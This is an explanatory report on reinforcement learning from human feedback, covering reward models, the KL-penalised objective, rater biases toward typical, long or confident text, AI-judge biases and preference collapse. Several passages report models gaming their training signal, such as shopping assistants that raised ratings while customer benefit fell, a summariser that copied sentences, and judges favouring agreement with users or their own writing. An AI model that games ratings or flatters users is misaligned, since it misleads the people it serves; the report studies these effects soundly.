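# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the bias toward immediately appealing outputs

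## How do human preferences train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they would choose. The language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT in 2022, and most leading assistants since then have been trained with it or a closely related method.

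Critics often argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whatever pleases on a short reading. They say that raters prefer familiar, simple writing to original, complex writing, and that training models to follow this preference narrows the range of text they produce. Whether this is true depends on how raters choose, how the training algorithm uses their choices, and what else happens to a model before its release.

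### From base model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has not been trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

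Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. The classic method comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers. They then trained the model to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT teaches a model what an answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better.

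The model generated between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each recording which of two responses the contractor ranked higher. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on the loss of variety in trained models, uses the example of a request for a joke about coffee. In the stock joke, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Alternatives include a pun on "depresso" and the line "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself". A rater who compares the mugging joke with the cold-brew joke and picks the mugging joke has produced one preference pair. The pair does not show whether the rater laughed or only recognised it as a joke from having heard it before.

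### Turning choices into a score

The next step fits a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number. The fit rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad s_i = e^{r(x,y_i)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. Each response has a strength $s_i$, the exponential of its score, and the probability that the rater prefers it is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. This equals the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ applied to the difference between the scores, so only that difference matters, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model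 to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. This quantity is large when the model gives the rejected response the higher score.

If 60 of 100 raters pick the mugging joke over the cold-brew joke, the gap in scores that reproduces this split is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. This gap reflects how often raters prefer a response, not how strongly. A joke that 60 people find slightly better gets the same advantage as one that 60 people love and 40 cannot stand. The formula also gives each response one score for everybody, so it cannot distinguish two audiences with opposite tastes from one audience that is unsure.

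The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained for the InstructGPT project predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor would have. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time.

### Training against the score

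In the last step the model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards whatever scored well. No person rates anything during this step; the reward model stands in for them. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

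Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible responses, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over prompts and over the model's responses to them, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses. It measures how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

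If the reference model tells the mugging joke one time in five and the trained model tells it every time, the divergence is $\ln 5$, about 1.6. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summarising news, which would make the penalty here 0.16. If every other coffee joke scores 0.41 lower, telling the mugging joke every time raises the average reward by 0.33, about twice the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which determines how far the model shifts towards the higher-scoring joke.

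Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from putting all its probability on a few responses, keeps the text coherent, and keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model is reliable only on responses somewhat like those that people compared, so a high score on a very different response may mean very little.

The method succeeds at producing responses that raters prefer. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. These results don't answer the criticism that the method favors immediately appealing outputs, because that criticism is about the raters' preferences themselves. Besides being preferred, InstructGPT invented information about half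 as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come from a supplied text.

### Variants and present-day recipes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. It reads both responses and picks one, often guided by written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The approach is attractive largely because it is cheaper: Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI preference less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as low in noise but high in bias, though he also lists several systematic biases in human raters. In the rest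 of this report, "preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and their variants, whether the rater is a human or a language model.

With checkable rewards, a program replaces the human rater. It decides whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. No such program exists for coffee jokes. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on reward design, treats checkable rewards and RLHF as one objective with two definitions of $r$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, says that preference training teaches taste using a learned judge, while checkable rewards use a program as the judge.

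A finished assistant has usually been through several of these training stages. Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then checkable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. The recipe for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ended with a mixture of checkable rewards and preference-based reward models. Makers of the leading commercial models disclose less, and according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected. If an assistant tells the mugging joke every time, the cause may be the human raters, the example answers, an AI judge or another stage. Studies that compare saved versions of one model before and after a given stage can help identify which.

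### What the rater sees

In a project like InstructGPT, raters are paid contractors who follow a set of instructions to compare two or more responses to a prompt. Somebody else usually wrote the prompt, so the rater has to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess may be wrong, and that their contractors could not see how a response would be used. At one stage they asked contractors to mark responses as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about later use. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

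Each comparison records little about the rater's preference. Some early projects let raters express the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced it to a winner and a loser before fitting the reward model. Raters also work through many items, and a quick method of judging lets them do more. Ordinary users who choose between two responses in a chat product have the advantage of judging answers to their own requests, but they too choose before they have done anything with the answer.

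Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation right after it ends and again when a related event occurs, such as a booking confirmation after a request for travel advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings to 71 of 182 conversations. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downwards. The study shows that people sometimes revise their ratings, but eight participants are too few to estimate reliably how often they do.

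Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out whether the product met the requirement. Satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell. In training, a language model played the customer and gave the ratings, so the result concerns the timing of ratings and is not direct evidence about human taste.

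Jokes suffer less from this problem than travel advice does, since most people only read a joke briefly anyway. But a rater who sees one pair of jokes at a time can't tell that the model now gives everyone the same mugging joke, which may well be the better of the two in every comparison. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an entry on the website gwern.net, makes the same point about users, who can see the loss of variety across a whole body of outputs but not on first casual use.

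### Where the worry came from

RLHF was first used on simulated robots and Atari games, and the trouble with quick judgements appeared soon after researchers applied it to text. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four summaries and trained a model on the choices. The model became a "smart copier", as they called it, lifting whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The researchers concluded that raters had evaluated something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, though, while more freely worded ones often were not. In a different case,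 InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at speed, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their own instruction to reward epistemic humility. From 2022, a separate complaint spread that trained models kept giving the same few answers, a problem that became known as mode collapse.

### Four claims in one

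Some definitions are needed before these complaints can be sorted. *Immediate appeal* is how well a response pleases a rater on one short reading. *Depth* is value that shows only on close reading, expert examination or use. *Originality* is novelty joined to value, so a bizarre coffee joke that nobody finds funny does not count. The criticism then contains four claims:

1. Raters favour immediate appeal, even at the expense of other qualities.
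2. Training amplifies this preference.
3. Outputs become less diverse, in wording or in meaning.
4. Outputs become less deep or less original.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false, but writers on the subject often don't separate them. *Verbalized Sampling* moves from raters' taste to amplification to lost diversity in a single argument, and *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the loss of "diversity" and the loss of "creativity" as more or less the same.

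Researchers can measure raters' taste for the familiar without training a model, by varying the familiarity of equally good responses and counting which ones raters choose. Amplification is the gap between those counts and the trained model's behaviour. If 60% of raters pick the mugging joke and the trained model tells it 95% of the time, the training procedure has exaggerated the raters' preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the objective above can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Their argument does not require raters to prefer the familiar.

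Measuring how a training stage affects diversity requires many responses to the same prompt from the same model before and after that stage. Diversity does not necessarily fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can correct either too much or too little diversity. The paper also cites evidence that preference training reduces diversity, which is another reason to measure the stages separately.

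To tell whether a trained model has lost depth or originality, someone has to judge the outputs that disappeared. Ninety of a base model's hundred coffee jokes may fail as jokes, and a trained model that no longer writes those ninety is less diverse but no worse. A model could also score well on any measure of variety by producing a hundred different puns on "latte", none of which a comedian would keep.

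## What do raters reward besides quality?

The first of the four claims is that raters favour immediate appeal. *Verbalized Sampling* tests one version of this claim, that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to choose the more typical of two equally good responses. The paper measures a text's typicality by the probability a base model gives it, which is high for whatever was common in the model's training text.

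### Measuring typicality bias

The test treats the score behind raters' choices as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness. In the middle term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now a base model, and the logarithm measures how typical the response is, since it is higher for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The researchers wanted to estimate the weight $\alpha$, which is zero if raters reward usefulness alone. A positive $\alpha$ gives the more typical of two equally useful responses an advantage, which training may then enlarge.

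Nobody can observe real usefulness, so the researchers used correctness as a proxy. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset contains separate human ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs in which two responses to the same prompt had the same correctness rating. When they fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these pairs, the difference in typicality, averaged per token, predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

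A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, the more typical response would win about 59% of the time, close to the 60–40 split imagined earlier for the mugging joke. The researchers also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The weights on typicality fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but these pairs differed about twice as much in typicality, so one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

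An appendix extends the comparison to four preference datasets and five smaller base models. Depending on the model and dataset, the base model gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result. The appendix describes no matching on correctness, so the preferred responses may be more typical because they are better. GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, and another has both human and AI labels.

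*Verbalized Sampling* draws on older psychology research for an explanation. The mere-exposure effect, which the paper traces to work by Robert Zajonc in 1968, is the tendency to like things more after encountering them often. Research on processing fluency, by Reber and colleagues and by Alter and Oppenheimer among others, suggests that people judge material to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Mere exposure helps the mugging joke because the rater has heard it before, while fluency would help any joke that reads smoothly, including a new one. The HelpSteer test cannot separate the two effects, because a base model's probability reflects what is common in its training text and nobody recorded what each rater had read.

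### Equal correctness is not equal quality

Helpfulness depends on more than correctness. Two explanations of compound interest can be equally correct while one is clear and complete and the other rambles, drops words and omits the example the user asked for. The clear one will probably be more predictable to a base model, and a sensible rater will prefer it. The regression would count that preference towards $\alpha$ even though it isn't a bias. The regression also has no term for length, so if longer responses are more predictable per token, some of the estimated preference for typicality may be a preference for length.

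Separating typicality from quality is difficult even when researchers set out to do it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used the small open model Zephyr to try to write pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. First they asked it for stories to which it would assign a probability below 10%, but these were no less predictable. Next they raised the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Predictability fell in 19 of 20 pairs, but some stories became incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that the next line says "hasn't existed for centuries". Finally they selected more and less predictable stories from ordinary output, and two of the four less predictable stories that they read had breaks in logic.

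The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs and more creative in six. Eight pairs, some chosen for being extreme, can't support a general estimate, but they illustrate how a reader who doesn't prefer familiar text could still choose typical text most of the time, because the unusual text was often broken.

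The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typicality. It is much weaker evidence of a typicality bias as defined above, because the two responses must be equally good. A stronger test would have raters compare the same content in more and less typical wording, with independent checks that the quality had not changed.

### Length, lists and confidence

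*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from 35 countries talked to 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. The paper compares replies to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen.

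Length had the strongest association with the scores. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. A computed measure of relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. These are moderate effects, since the scores within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two replies from the same model, the advantage of length shrank to 1.8 points.

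Raters who prefer longer replies are not necessarily rewarding padding. The median reply in PRISM had only 57 words, so a longer one may well contain something useful. Isolating the effect of padding requires lengthening a response without adding content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses.

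On average across the five features, people mildly disfavoured the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12). Lists were an exception, and people chose them about as often as reward models did. These raters had to give detailed reasons for their choices, which may have made them read more closely than raters usually do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a weaker preference for formatting in a smaller test, where two people chose the formatted version in 57% of 60 verdicts. The margin of error was about 13 points, so they could have had no preference.

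Observed preference data shows a similar mixture. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train reward models. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. They describe the labels as human, but *Verbalized Sampling* classes the dataset as a hybrid, so the figure may partly reflect AI preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen responses in its data were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones, but that each feature had only a limited influence by itself.

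Confidence can hide mistakes from raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, marked specific errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

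Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show how much an assertive tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assured. The experiment on errors is more informative because it compares the crowdworkers' judgments with a separate check of the same answers. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another much more about refusals.

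First impressions also affect ratings that should be independent of them. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. If the correctness ratings in HelpSteer have the same weakness, a fluent but wrong response could get the same correctness score as a clumsy but accurate one. Matching on that score would then hide part of the raters' bias, so the estimate of $\alpha$ could be too low as well as too high.

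The evidence on agreement with the user depends on who is rating. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that found a preference for responses that agree with the user. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, but they were reading replies to someone else's opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. Flattery is probably less persuasive when it is aimed at someone else, so the experiment may understate how much users favor agreement when they rate answers to their own messages.

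In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where members of the public have cast more than 250,000 votes comparing anonymous models. They suspect that longer, more confident answers with more emojis win votes even when the information is no better, and that some visitors vote without reading both answers properly. They have not measured either effect, and unpaid visitors may behave differently from contractors.

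### Do raters favour simple writing?

Raters seem to slightly prefer complex writing to simple writing. Hosking and colleagues also instructed models to use either short words and simple language, as if talking to a child, or long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. The more complex answers got slightly higher quality scores, and perceived complexity correlated with quality at 0.53.

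The study found no clear sign that complex wording makes an answer seem more trustworthy than it is. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not change significantly with complexity, while the researchers' checks found fewer factual errors in the complex answers. Crowdworkers were, however, worse at noticing repetition in complex answers. Complexity is also hard to separate from assertiveness, because people rated simply worded answers as less assertive. Some of the apparent reward for complexity may therefore be a reward for assertiveness.

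Jargon gives a similarly mixed result. In the Skywork data, the response with jargon was labelled as preferred in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response had any. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people liked the jargon version less than we would expect from that figure. Readers may like technical terms that come with expertise but dislike them when they add nothing.

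None of these experiments varied the complexity of the ideas, so they don't show whether raters reject complex ideas written in plain language. An answer can state a commonplace in technical terms or make a difficult argument in short words. The same reader can also like both lists and technical terms, since lists make an answer easy to scan and technical terms make it look expert. Both have immediate appeal, but only the preference for lists is a preference for simplicity.

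### What people say they want

Before talking to any model, the PRISM participants rated how important different qualities were to them. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 90 and factual accuracy 89. Creativity averaged 70, the second lowest of the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues analysed. The survey did not ask about length or formatting. Yet these mattered at least as much to the scores participants gave the models' responses as the researchers' computed measures of the seven qualities did.

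Using the computed measures, Chen and colleagues found almost no link between how highly participants valued one of the seven qualities and how much weight they gave it when scoring replies. The average effect was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08. This could mean that people don't know what they want, but the measures were also poor. The one for creativity, for example, was based on how varied a reply's vocabulary was. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to the models that others had found strong in it.

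These impressions were correlated with style, however. Participants perceived longer replies as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They perceived replies with lists and headings as more helpful and more creative, which is a problem for using creativity ratings to reward originality. The associations were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 to 0.09) and don't show that style caused the impressions, since a longer reply may seem more informative because it contains more information.

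In free-text comments after each conversation, automatic rules detected requests for longer or more detailed replies from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. Both figures are too low, because the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. Still, they suggest that many people who rewarded length wanted longer answers. Participants who asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores.

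The weight on length varied considerably between people, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 on a common scale. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven rewards shorter replies. A single shared score can't fit both that minority and the majority. But personal adjustments are hard to learn from a handful of conversations. The best source of personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

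Raters' explanations don't reliably show what influenced their choices. PRISM participants' stated reasons for a choice were closely associated with their impression of the chosen reply (a standardised association of 0.55) but barely with its relative length (0.045). A participant who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be describing that impression accurately without knowing that length contributed to it.

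### How AI judges compare with people

AI judges share some human preferences and exaggerate others, so evidence about human taste doesn't automatically apply to AI feedback. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The judges' choices also differed widely from people's on padding and vagueness. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose formatted text 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two human annotators did, while GPT-4o's rate was close to the annotators'.

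Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, their choices had a correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. A model that learns from human choices can therefore end up rewarding a feature that people mildly dislike when they see it in isolation. However, the reward models did not favor agreement with the user any more than people did.

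AI judges may also have a typicality bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured the perplexity of paired responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Perplexity is low when the judge can easily predict the text. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the users' choices. Four of six older open models favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and so did a set of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the responses.

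This comparison separates predictability from quality better than the HelpSteer test does. If predictable responses are better, users should prefer them too, so the gap between judges and users is harder to explain by quality. The judges may still have been overvaluing some other feature that goes with low perplexity, such as length.

Wataoka and colleagues went further and proposed that familiarity explains why AI judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 showed this favouritism most clearly. It agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, however, and later studies cast doubt on the explanation:

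- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, even among the texts they could predict most easily, judges still favoured their own work on a coding test. On a health test the favouritism nearly vanished.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the stated author of a text. Average scores were about 5.1 when the label named the judge itself and about 4.6 when it named another model, a difference that predictability cannot produce.
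- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

A judge can favor predictable text and have other biases too. These results limit how much predictability explains, but they don't overturn the finding that some judges favor predictable text more than people do.

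### Does training give judges a taste for the predictable?

Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and the AI judge that provides feedback is usually post-trained too. If training also strengthens the judge's preference for predictable writing, the judge will reward the change that training caused. To test this, Nik Khah and Bahreini's main study followed two families of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, from the base model onwards. OLMo-2 has four published stages: base, SFT, DPO, and a final one with checkable rewards. Zephyr has three, starting with the base model Mistral-7B and ending with DPO.

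Each stage wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured how unpredictable each story was to the other family's base model, in nats per token (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Each stage then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, with every pair shown in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story being the better one. They estimated how far this probability moved towards the more predictable story, holding length fixed.

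To check that each judge could do the job at all, they also asked it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time and the result was clearly above chance. In the table, the lean is the shift in choice probability, in percentage points, for each nat of difference in surprise. A positive number means the judge leaned towards the more predictable story.

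| Stage | Surprise caused by its stories | Lean towards the predictable story when judging "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story, asked for "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story, asked for "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | +5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | +4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | +6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | +6.9 | 98% | 48% |
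| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

Stories from both model families became more predictable, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change came during SFT, before any preference training. A second measure compared how predictable the stories were to each family's final model relative to its base model. This measure kept rising during DPO, the preference-training stage, so preference training seems to have moved the writing towards the family's own style without making it more predictable to an outside model.

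As judges, the models hardly changed in the predicted direction. Between the base and final stages, OLMo-2's lean grew by about one percentage point per nat, and Zephyr's moved the other way. The average pair differed by less than half a nat, so OLMo-2's lean grew by about half a point on such a pair. This estimate is quite uncertain because the study used only ten prompts. The upper 95% bound on the growth is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most, so OLMo-2's original lean could have doubled without the study detecting it.

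The study also has a confound that the researchers could not remove. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, and the more predictable story usually came from the more trained model. A judge that penalized predictable writing but rewarded other improvements from training could therefore look neutral. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, some of the estimates changed sign. They report only that they did not detect the growth they were looking for, and draw no conclusion about whether a judge favors or penalizes predictable writing. The models were also small, and many current judges are far larger.

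These results are compatible with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished models with people but didn't follow any model through training. A judge may start to favor predictable text during pretraining and keep that preference largely unchanged afterwards. OLMo-2's base model already leaned that way, and it was the only judge whose lean under "better" was clearly different from zero. Zephyr's base model had no such lean, so this explanation doesn't fit every model. Nik Khah and Bahreini also describe a 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues in which an AI judge of creative writing preferred a style typical of AI to people's less predictable writing. That study also looked at a finished judge, so it doesn't show that post-training created the preference.

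The word "creative" caused a larger problem. When asked which story was more creative, both base models passed the check with scrambled text, and every trained model failed it. Most of the trained models tended to choose a story by its position. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, and the researchers suspect that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. All the models passed when asked which story was better. The failure may be specific to scrambled text, since the judges' choices between real stories did depend on the stories. But a developer who used such a judge to reward "creativity" could end up rewarding oddity or no particular quality.

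After training, both the Zephyr and OLMo-2 families also gave more weight to length when judging creativity and became more sensitive to the order of the stories. When judging which story was better, Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew, while OLMo-2 increasingly favoured shorter ones.

Larger AI judges can have strong preferences in fiction that people don't share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that AI judges strongly favoured creative writing by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It suggests that one possible cause is sensitivity to surface features such as sentence length. The study's human readers agreed with one another at rates close to chance. Training a model on the AI judges' verdicts would consistently push it towards one kind of writing, even though the human readers had no shared preference.

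## How can a slight preference come to dominate a model's outputs?

If 60 of 100 raters pick the mugging joke, training with a weak KL penalty can produce a model that tells it almost every time. This requires only that the reward model fit the votes and that training fully maximise the objective. The objective's exact solution gives the size of the effect in this ideal case.

### The exact solution

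For a single prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ brings everything under one logarithm:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a distribution that does:

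$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)/\beta=\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$. Xiao and colleagues give this proof and credit the result to the paper that introduced DPO.

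The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. In a comparison of two responses $Z$ cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap in rewards back into votes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

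Training thus raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. In the earlier example, the reference model told the mugging joke one time in five, and raters preferred it 60–40 to every alternative, which is odds of 1.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, giving about 58. Multiplying the joke's starting odds of 1 to 4 by 58 gives about 14 to 1, so the ideal trained model tells it 94% of the time.

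### From 51–49 to nearly always

Two responses with equal probability under the reference model illustrate the effect of $\beta$. If 51% of raters prefer the first, the reward gap is $\ln(51/49)$, or about 0.04. The table shows the first response's share of outputs at the exact optimum.

| Raters who prefer the first response | Share of outputs at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
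| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, the ideal model always gives the majority's response, even if raters favored it by only 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when a model all but ignores what a minority of raters prefer.

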